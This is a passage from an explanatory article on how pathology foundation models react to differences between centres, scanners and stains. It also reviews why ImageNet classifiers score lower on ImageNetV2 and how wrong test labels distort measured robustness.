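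De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow reached 0.93, and Phikon-v2 had 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. From the vectors of every model, a logistic regression could identify which centre a tile came from with 93 to 99% accuracy, but it could identify the cancer type with only 69 to 83% accuracy.

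The centre also influenced the mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified tiles by a vote among their nearest neighbours and examined which neighbours had caused wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the tile. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

PathoROB extended the comparison to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. More data therefore tends to help, though a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions. These scores look better than the earlier ratios, but they come from other tissue collections. UNI2-h fell below the halfway point in the first study, with a ratio under 1,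 and above it in PathoROB, with an average of about 0.76.

### What an average index hides

The revised index also has a weakness, which is that it can leave out most of a dataset's tiles. A tile contributes only if at least one of its k nearest neighbours shares its biology but not its centre (SO), or its centre but not its biology (OS). Often, all k share both. Grisi and colleagues applied 20 models to Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset with 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue. With k = 11, only 10 to 46% of the tiles contributed, depending on the model, so the models' scores were based on different sets of tiles.

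Their alternative, CRoMa, searches outward from each tile until it has found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours. It then compares the mean distances to the two groups:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If the mean distance is 0.2 to the SO neighbours and 0.3 to the OS neighbours, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that tiles of a different tissue from the same centre are closer, on average, than tiles of the same tissue from other centres.

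On Camelyon, the median margin was 0.20 for the best models, Virchow2 and CONCH, and −0.44 for the worst, Hibou-L. Thirteen of the 20 models had a positive median. Virchow2 still had a margin of zero or less on 12.9% of tiles, and Hibou-L on 99.3%. DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs, had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue. Pretraining on pathology slides evidently made the features better for recognising tissue, but in many models it also made them reflect more strongly which centre a slide came from.

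Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin matters for a finished classifier with a PathoROB experiment that trains linear classifiers on increasingly biased data. The class and the centre are unrelated in the first training set, but by the last, the class can be inferred from the centre. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the bias grew, with rank correlations across the three datasets of 0.88 to 0.93 for tissue from the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 for tissue from other centres. The older index predicted the losses at the training centres about equally well (0.86 to 0.92), so the margin adds little for ranking models and is useful in practice for showing which tiles are at risk.

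### Separating the scanner from the stain and the patients

Medical centres differ in their scanners, stains, tissue preservation and patients, and none of the results so far separate the effects of these differences. Separating them is especially hard in TCGA (The Cancer Genome Atlas), a public collection that many pathology studies use, because each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type. De Jong and colleagues warn that removing information about the centre from the vectors afterwards may also remove medical information, because patients' disease risk also differs between centres.

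In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five devices. Each slide came from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital. Two of the devices were the same Hamamatsu model and served as a control. They resampled all images to the same resolution and ran them through 14 networks: 13 pathology models and a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

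For each slide scanned on one device, they searched the scans from another device for the most similar average vector and checked whether it came from the same slide. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, every network found the right slide almost every time. Between a Grundium scanner and a Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 found it in 81.8% of cases and Phikon-v2 in only 25.8%. Differences in patient or stain cannot explain these failures, because both devices scanned the same glass slides.

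Staining probably has an even larger effect. The PLISM dataset contains sections of 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) includes a test in which seven foundation models were given a tile and had to find the one from the same location in another image among 256 candidates. They succeeded for 75 to 98% of tiles when only the scanner changed, and for 56 to 83% when only the stain changed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the stain, because the differently stained tiles come from neighbouring sections and don't contain exactly the same cells.

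A high robustness index does not guarantee success at this kind of matching. Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 have average PathoROB indices of 0.861 and 0.470, yet they matched tiles almost equally often across scanners (85.4% and 85.8%) and equally often across stains (69.6% for both). Virchow2 was also among the models most sensitive to the scanner in the Stockholm study, although it leads on Camelyon. This is probably because the tests make different comparisons. All candidates in a matching test come from the same scanner and stain, so a shift that moves every vector by the same amount does little harm. The index looks for nearest neighbours among tiles from different centres, where such a shift can change which tile is nearest. The index also uses coarse classes such as tumour and normal tissue, while matching depends on fine differences between similar samples.

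Neither kind of test shows that size alone solves the problem. Asif and Minhas (2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models were consistently more robust than older convolutional networks under eleven kinds of realistic image change, but larger models brought diminishing returns. In the Stockholm study, H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate H-Optimus-0, was usually more consistent across scanners than the large original. The two most robust models, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were trained on images paired with text. Thiringer and colleagues could not tell whether the text or the greater variety of images that came with it made these models more robust.

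A model can also score well on a robustness measure for the wrong reason. The ResNet-50 had the smallest distances between scans of the same slide, but only because it gave all slides similar vectors. It was poor at finding the matching slide and at predicting the clinical properties of the tumours.

### How the ranking can hold while the probabilities move

Thiringer and colleagues trained small classifiers on each network's vectors for TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide breast cancer treatment. They tested the classifiers on the Stockholm slides, separately for each scanner. AUC changed little between scanners, except that it was somewhat lower for grade on one Grundium device. But the predicted probabilities differed systematically between most pairs of scanners.

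These findings are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the cases. Suppose that changing the scanner adds the same vector δ to the features of every slide. The score of each slide then changes from w · z + b to w · z + b + w · δ. Every score moves by the same amount, so the order stays the same, but every probability changes. Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 0.5:

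| Slide | True grade | Probability of high grade, scanner A | Probability of high grade, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Low | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | High | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 | High | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The AUC is 1.0 on both scanners, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four slides correctly only on scanner A. On scanner B, it misclassifies slide 2 as positive.

Real scanners come fairly close to this simple picture. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plotted H-Optimus-0's vectors for PLISM tiles with one stain. The cloud of points kept a similar shape from scanner to scanner, which suggests a nearly constant offset. The offset can't be exactly constant, since AUC varied a little in Stockholm and the slide classifiers there were not purely linear.

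Thiringer and colleagues compared probabilities between scanners, not with the share of cases that turned out positive, so their curves don't show which scanner's probabilities were right. But if the same patients receive systematically different probabilities on two devices, the classifier can be well calibrated on at most one of them. A hospital that copies a decision threshold from another site may therefore get more false alarms or more missed cases, even if a validation study reported the same AUC at both sites.

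The changes were large enough to alter diagnoses. The team measured how consistently a classifier gave a patient the same class across all five scanners, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on the receptor HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. The models with the highest AUC were not the most consistent, although the confidence intervals for AUC overlapped among the newer models.

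Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found similar variation in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on six devices and predicted mutations in the EGFR gene, which doctors use to choose a treatment. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the score s across scanners by the absolute value of its mean. The average ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across the five foundation models they tested. This measure is somewhat unstable, because dividing by a mean score near zero, which corresponds to a probability near 0.5, can make a small disagreement look large.

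### Training with matched scans

The simplest remedy is to train the small classifier on more varied examples. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, tested seven models on soft tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. They rated the models more favourably than the Stockholm team did, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, and found that adding a few slides with varied stains to the training data helped further. But they mostly measured accuracy, which can stay high even when the predicted probabilities change.

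Recolouring images to a common standard and statistically aligning the vectors from different centres also help, but in PathoROB, combining them did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

Carloni and colleagues used matched scans to train a small network h, which they placed between the frozen foundation model and the classifier. Their ScanGen loss brings together the vectors of one specimen m from scanners 1 and 2, and pushes apart those of two specimens m and n from the same scanner:

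L = (1 − α) · d(m₁, m₂)² + α · max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²

Here d is the distance between the outputs of h. The second term stops mattering once two specimens are at least r apart, and α sets the balance between the terms. Without the second term, h could satisfy the loss by giving every specimen the same vector. The team trained h on 54 of the specimens with this loss, together with the ordinary loss for predicting EGFR mutations on public slides. They tested it on 224 other specimens:

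| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Variation between scanners without ScanGen | Variation between scanners with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

The variation fell for every model, though by only 8% for GigaPath. The gains in AUC are small for a test set of this size, and Carloni and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. The scanners in the table also appeared in training, but when the team trained with only three types of scanner and tested on all six, the variation still fell by 27%. Of all the pairs, two similar Leica scanners appeared together most often in the least successful combinations, so the variety of the scanners seems to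 matter as well as their number.

Because ScanGen leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains h for one task, a laboratory must repeat the procedure for every new task. Filiot and colleagues instead fine-tuned ten foundation models themselves. In one model, the score for matching across scanners rose from 0.91 to about 0.99 out of 1, and the improvement began about eight layers earlier in the network. As of September 2026, their preprint did not describe the training objective or the data, so other groups could not repeat the work.

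SPECTRA, the method presented in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, comes with published code. It adds small trainable matrices to the foundation model, amounting to less than 5% of its parameters, and trains only these:

1. The program picks two combinations of scanner and stain from PLISM, a and b, and 900 tissue locations.
2. The model computes a vector for each location under both combinations.
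3. For each location i under a, the loss rewards similarity to the same location under b, relative to all 900 locations under b:

   L_i = −log [ exp(c_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_ij / τ) ]

Here c_ij is the cosine similarity between location i under a and location j under b, and τ = 0.07. The full method also changes the weights of tiles with similar tissue, but this change made little difference to the index.

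All candidates in step 3 share the same scanner and stain, so the model cannot use either to find the right tile. It has to rely on the tissue. The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training and used them for the matching tests in this table:

| Foundation model | Average PathoROB index | Tiles matched across scanners | Tiles matched across stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 85.8% → 99.5% | 69.6% → 89.7% |
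| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 86.8% → 99.5% | 68.2% → 91.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 93.9% → 99.7% | 76.1% → 91.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75.2% → 99.1% | 56.0% → 88.3% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 97.8% → 99.5% | 83.0% → 91.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 75.8% → 99.7% | 59.7% → 93.1% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85.4% → 99.1% | 69.6% → 90.3% |

The gains in the index are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same index to decide which version of each fine-tuned model to keep. The matching tests used new scanners and stains, but the tissue locations had appeared in training. Stronger evidence comes from CPTAC, a separate cancer collection with 38 classification tasks. The average AUC there rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038.

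Fine-tuning did not fix calibration. On THUNDER, a general benchmark for pathology models, the average calibration error rose for four of the seven models, and for three of these the rise exceeded the variation between training runs. The training objective concerns only the similarity of vectors, so there is no direct reason to expect a later classifier's probabilities to become more accurate.

Accuracy also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on one THUNDER dataset drawn from TCGA, by an average of five points in those 20. The models may have lost biological detail, for instance because PLISM treats neighbouring sections with different cells as identical. Or they may have lost some ability to recognise the site, which raises the score on TCGA because site and cancer type are correlated there. The gains on CPTAC make a general loss of biological detail less likely, but don't rule out a loss in tissues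 that CPTAC doesn't cover.

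## Why do ImageNet classifiers score lower on a repeated ImageNet test set?

A new scanner or camera accounts for at least part of the losses described so far, but a similar loss can appear even when researchers try to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the collection of two well-known test sets as exactly as they could, and every classifier they tried scored lower on the new images. Later studies traced much of the loss to how people had selected and labelled the images.

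### Repeating the collection

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for photographs of each class and asked crowd workers which ones showed it. The commonly used version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, which most researchers treat as the test set. For CIFAR-10, paid students sorted very small pictures from a larger collection, Tiny Images, into ten classes.

By 2019, researchers had tuned and compared classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Reusing a test set this way can inflate scores, a problem called adaptive overfitting. A new test set would reveal the problem, because nobody could have tuned the existing classifiers to it.

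For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They searched Flickr for each class, following the original documentation, and kept photographs from about the same years as the originals.
2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw grids of 48 images for one class, with its definition and a Wikipedia link, and ticked every image that contained the object. At least ten workers saw each grid.
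3. Each grid also included a few of the original validation images. The researchers could thus estimate the selection frequency (the share of workers who confirm that an image shows the proposed class) for old and new images alike.
4. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original images.
5. They checked the result by eye and removed wrongly labelled images.

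The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, the team drew new pictures from Tiny Images and matched the keywords within each class, and two of its graduate students sorted the pictures. That test set has 2,000 images.

| Test set | Classifier | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network of the time | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
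| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, best of the time | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every classifier lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain these drops, because it moves a score by about one point on a test set of 10,000 images. But the ranking hardly changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third on ImageNet, and AlexNet stayed 64th out of at least 65.

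### Why the pattern counts against overfitting

Let A(S) be a classifier's accuracy on the original test images S, and A(D) its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images collected in the same way. A(S′) and A(D′) are the same quantities for the new collection. The drop then splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

A(S) − A(D) is the part of the drop caused by overfitting to the old test images, A(D) − A(D′) is the part caused by differences between the two collections, and A(D′) − A(S′) is the part caused by chance.

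The scores of a single classifier cannot separate overfitting from a difference between the collections, but a comparison of many classifiers gives a clue. Later classifiers have been through more rounds of tuning against the same images, so overfitting should inflate their scores most. Accuracy on the new images would then level off while accuracy on the old ones kept rising. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On both datasets, the classifiers lay close to a straight line with a slope above 1:

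CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

On the line fitted to the ImageNet results, a classifier with 60% accuracy on the original test set scores 46.4% on the new one, a loss of 13.6 points. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the original scores 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points. Gains on the original test set therefore carried over in full to the new images.

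Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not rule out overfitting in which tuning raised all scores by the same amount, since that would not change the slope. Testing for this would require images from the original collection that somebody had kept hidden ever since, and they knew of none.

They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they made two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same Flickr candidates. Threshold0.7 contains only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages contains the ten most frequently selected images of each class.

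| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (the usual ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three versions, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. This is about as large as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the convolutional networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

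The classifiers scored lower on the Threshold0.7 images (middle row) than on the original images, which is odd because workers confirmed the Threshold0.7 images much more readily. The original images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71 in the same experiment.

### How matching on a noisy measurement picks harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. An image's true selection frequency s is the share of all possible workers who would confirm its label. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of s, and the likely value of s given that estimate depends on the pool the image came from. The original images had already passed ImageNet's selection, so most were clear examples of their class, while the Flickr candidates were unsorted search results.

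Suppose that the true frequencies of the original images follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution and those of the candidates a Beta(2, 2) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has the mean a / (a + b), so the averages here are 0.8 and 0.5. Now take one image from each pool, and let seven of ten workers confirm each. By Bayes' rule, the confirmations add to a and the refusals to b:

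Original image: Beta(8 + 7, 2 + 3) = Beta(15, 5), expected s = 15/20 = 0.75

Candidate: Beta(2 + 7, 2 + 3) = Beta(9, 5), expected s = 9/14 ≈ 0.64

Both images have the same recorded value of 0.7, but the candidate is probably harder. By chance, the responses of the ten workers are more likely to have made the original's value too low and the candidate's too high. Matching the two pools on the recorded value therefore fills the new test set with images that are harder than their counterparts.

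The problem cannot show up in the votes used for the matching, because the two sets agree on those votes by construction. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of rigged coins, which always land heads, with coins from a fair pile. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time and will look rigged, and only more flips can show that they are fair. The same effect could explain the odd result for Threshold0.7. Lucky votes account for part of its images' 0.85, whereas nobody had used the new votes to choose the original images.

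More votes reduce the bias. If 70 of 100 workers confirm each image in the example, the expected frequencies are 0.71 and 0.69. Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a general case, in which the candidates follow Beta(α, β), the originals follow Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers judge each image. The matched set is then a mixture of the two distributions:

n / (n + α + β) × originals + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × candidates

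With α = β = 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% like the originals and 29% like the unsorted candidates. With forty workers, the set is 91% like the originals.

### Measuring again with forty workers

To check whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues showed every ImageNetV2 image and part of the original validation set to 40 new workers per image. Each grid mixed images from both sets, so the workers could not tell which set an image came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, respectively. ImageNetV2 was therefore about 2 points higher in the earlier measurement but 4.5 points lower in the new one.

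Both values rose, probably because the second team only admitted workers with a good record and paid them more. To rule this out as the cause of the reversal, Engstrom and colleagues went back to the 2019 votes and used five of each image's votes to choose images and the rest to check them. The average was 0.71 on the votes used for choosing and 0.69 on the rest. Using five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

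They then estimated what classifiers would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original set:

adjusted accuracy = Σ_s (accuracy on new images with frequency s) × (share of original images with frequency s)

As an invented example, suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the clear new images and 50% of the unclear ones. If 60% of the new images are clear, it scores 68%. If 80% of the original images are clear, its adjusted accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. If it scored 76% on the original images, the larger share of unclear images in the new set would account for six of the eight lost points.

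| Estimate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 points |
| Adjustment with the frequencies from 40 workers | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The simple adjustment is still biased, because even 40 votes are noisy. The jackknife leaves out one worker at a time and uses the changes in the estimate to extrapolate to an unlimited number of workers. The last method fits smooth curves for the distribution of true frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency. It leaves about 30% of the original gap, but this figure depends on the shape of the curves. The 5.7-point estimate relies on fewer assumptions and already cuts the gap in half.

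The remaining gap may be even smaller. Some workers tick more images than others whatever the grid shows, and the model does not account for this. Two groups of workers had accepted the original images, one when ImageNet was made and one in 2019, while only the second group had accepted the new images. But part of the remaining gap could be overfitting or a real difference between the collections, and the method cannot separate these.

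The correction also weakens the 2019 finding that better classifiers lose less accuracy. After adjustment, the slope of the ImageNet line is 1.01 ± 0.09, which is no longer clear evidence for that finding. A slope of 1 is still evidence against strong overfitting, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out mild overfitting.

This means that the two test sets were not equally hard, but not that the labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong or that the classifiers' mistakes on it aren't real. We also can't tell from a low selection frequency what makes an image hard. The object may be tiny or oddly posed, the class may be obscure, or something else in the picture may have caught the workers' attention.

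### Counting every valid label

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) examines pictures that contain several objects. The usual scoring counts a valid answer as wrong if it differs from the recorded label, so a classifier that recognises objects equally well in two test sets will score lower on the one with more of these pictures.

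For the original images, they used the new labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), in which five raters judged each proposed label. That project left 46,837 images with at least one label and dropped the other 3,163. For ImageNetV2, they used new labels their own group had published in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). By these labels, about 16% of the original images and 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid answer.

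Anzaku and colleagues scored 315 classifiers in three ways:

| Scoring | Gap between the two sets, depending on the classifier |
|---|---|
| The top guess must match the recorded label | 6 to 14 points |
| The top guess may match any valid label | 0 to 11 points |
| As many guesses as the image has valid labels | 0 to 6 points |

Multi-label accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label. By this measure, the gap was below one point for 78 of the classifiers. The last row uses a stricter test. For an image with three valid labels, it measures how many of them are among the classifier's three highest-scoring classes. If the labels are "desk", "laptop" and "cup", and the classifier's top three classes are "laptop", "cup" and "keyboard", it has found two of the three labels.

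The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because Anzaku and colleagues averaged scores within groups of images that have the same number of labels, then averaged across the groups. Single-label images make up 84% of the relabelled original set but count as one group among several. The published formula also could not produce gaps of several points, because it checks all 1,000 classes, and a classifier with three wrong guesses on a three-label image would still be right about 994 of them. The gaps must come from some other calculation, presumably the share of valid labels found.

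Anzaku and colleagues compared images with equal numbers of labels and found that, in most cases, the classifiers still identified a smaller share of the labels in ImageNetV2, so they say that a difference remains. Their conclusion that the classifiers on average do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 is stronger than these results support.

A bigger problem is that the 16% and 48% figures come from separate projects. A project that accepts labels more readily will find more images with multiple valid labels in any collection. Anzaku and colleagues themselves report that when a single team labelled 1,000 images from each set, it found more than one valid label in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones.

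Suppose a classifier names a valid but unrecorded object in 30% of multi-label images. If 16% of the original images and 48% of the ImageNetV2 images are multi-label, this would lower its score by 9.6 points more on ImageNetV2 than on the original set, which is nearly the whole gap. If the shares are 30.0% and 34.4%, the difference would be only 1.3 points. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from differences in how the two relabelling projects annotated images, since generous labels for ImageNetV2 raise scores on that set alone.

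### How people do on the same images

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared 72 classifiers with five members of the research team on images from both test sets. Three of the five first labelled about 40,000 images from the two sets by reviewing 182,597 different predictions that the classifiers had made and deciding which were correct. All five then trained on other ImageNet images, with special exercises on dogs, insects and monkeys, and wrote a guide to easily confused classes.

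For the test, they labelled 1,000 images from each set in mixed order, taking a median of 26 seconds per image. The team scored the answers by multi-label accuracy.

| Participant | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes (pretrained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
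| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

The classifiers lost roughly 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the same people had judged the valid labels in both sets by the same rules. The five people tested lost less than one point each. With 1,000 images per set, chance can change the difference between one person's two scores by about two points, so people may find ImageNetV2 slightly harder, but their drop is unlikely to be as large as the classifiers'.

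Labellers A, B and C had seen the test images during the earlier review and might have remembered some despite a six-month break. Labellers D and E had not seen them, and their gaps were just as small. The people taking the test also helped decide which answers were valid, which remains a weakness. They judged the answers alongside the classifiers' predictions and could not see which answers were their own, but they presumably still shared a view of where one class ends and another begins.

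The human results are compatible with the findings of Engstrom and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A crowd worker scans 48 small pictures for one class and may overlook a cup at the back of a room. A trained labeller who studies a single picture, with a guide and example images, can find the cup or name something else that is there. An image can therefore have a low selection frequency and still be easy for an expert. The human results also show that most ImageNetV2 images contain enough information for a correct answer, so the classifiers' extra errors are avoidable in principle.

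Some of the drop also remains on images that people label quickly. For images with a median labelling time of at most a minute, Shankar and colleagues found that FixRes's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original test set to 92.3% on the repeated one, and ResNet-50's fell from 86.8% to 79.6%.

### Why the explanations overlap

The effects of selection frequency and multiple labels cannot simply be added, because they probably overlap. Engstrom and colleagues attributed 8.1 points of an 11.7-point gap to selection frequency. Anzaku and colleagues found that accepting any valid label removed at least five points for 78 of the classifiers they tested. The total, at least 13.1 points, is larger than the gap itself, though it is only rough because the two studies used different classifiers. In a cluttered picture, workers are more likely to miss the proposed object, which lowers the selection frequency,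 and a classifier is more likely to name a different object. Both corrections then remove the same error.

Selection frequency can explain why accuracy changed by 14 points across three sets with checked labels, and multiple labels can explain why some answers scored as errors were reasonable. Neither explains why trained people's accuracy barely changed. Most plausibly, ImageNetV2 contains more images that are small, cluttered or unusual, classifiers are more sensitive to such images than careful people are, and the usual scoring exaggerates the drop in accuracy. Outright label errors are an unlikely cause, since *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates their rate at 11.9% in ImageNetV2 and at 11.1% or 15.7% in the original set, depending on the relabelling.

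The gap persists in newer classifiers. Guo tested 36 models trained on image-text pairs or very large image collections. Under the usual scoring, they averaged 79% on the original images and 72% on ImageNetV2. The 2019 linear fit for ImageNet would predict about 67.5% for models with that original accuracy, so the newer models lose less than the older networks did.

Dividing the gap properly among its causes would require one team to relabel both sets by the same rules, collect new votes on selection frequency, and compare images that match on both. None of these studies did all of this. Shankar and colleagues came closest. They applied one set of rules to both sets and still found a gap of 5 to 8 points, but they did not adjust for selection frequency, which might have removed a good part of it.

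## How far do wrong test labels distort measured robustness?

Wrong labels explain little of the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, because both test sets contain roughly the same share of them. But when a target test set has more label errors than the source, those errors alone can make a classifier look less robust than it is.

### When mistakes are independent of the classifier

Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong, that these errors have nothing to do with how hard the images are, and that a classifier's true accuracy is a on a problem with K classes. On correctly labelled images the classifier scores when it is right, which contributes a(1 − e) to its measured accuracy. On wrongly labelled images it scores only when it makes a mistake that matches the recorded label. If mistakes are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, this contributes (1 − a)e / (K −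 1). Together:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (K − 1)

With many classes, the last term is close to zero. A classifier that is right on 90% of both source and target images then scores 85.5% on a source test set with 5% wrong labels and 76.5% on a target test set with 15% wrong labels. Measured accuracy drops nine points, although the classifier is equally accurate on both sets of images. With two classes, the scores would be 86% and 78%.

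If both test sets have the same share of wrong labels, the measured loss is instead slightly too small. With 12% wrong labels in each, a true fall from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 79.2% to 70.4%. Independent label errors can change the ranking of two classifiers only by chance, because measured accuracy rises with true accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes.

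Real label errors are rarely independent of the classifier, because the unclear images and lookalike classes that mislead people often mislead classifiers too. A more general formula allows for this:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on correctly labelled images + e × rate of repeating the wrong label

When wrong labels and classifier mistakes both cluster on hard images, the classifier is more accurate on the correctly labelled images than it is overall. In the extreme case, a 90% accurate classifier would make all its mistakes on the 15% of images with wrong labels. It would then score at least 85%, compared with the 76.5% that the first formula gives. If some of its mistakes matched the wrong labels, the score would be higher still.

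### What a full relabelling of ImageNet found

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and released the result as ReImageNet in August 2026. The team trained seven annotators, who worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they studied its images, wrote a definition of each class and changed misleading class names. They then drew a box around each object that stood out when they first looked at an image. They could use suggestions from an object detector and an image-text model.

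The team originally planned to label every visible object, but gave this up because the labels depended on how hard each annotator searched for objects only a few dozen pixels wide. A second round of checking, with suggestions from language models that also accept images, was still under way when the paper appeared.

About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 4,150 show an ImageNet class other than the recorded one, and 1,886 (3.8% of all images) show none of the 1,000 classes. More than one label is valid for 33.3% of the images. Earlier relabelling projects put that share at 11 to 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to an approach that was exhaustive from the start.

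The table gives accuracies in percent. The first two columns of figures cover all images that show at least one ImageNet class, and when the new labels are used, a prediction that matches any valid label counts as correct. The last two columns cover only images with a single valid label and use the new labels for scoring.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Images whose original label was right | Images whose original label was wrong |
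|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal) | 69.5 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP2 (image-text) | 85.8 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv3 (nearest neighbours) | 86.5 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 35.9 |
| EfficientNetV2 (supervised) | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |

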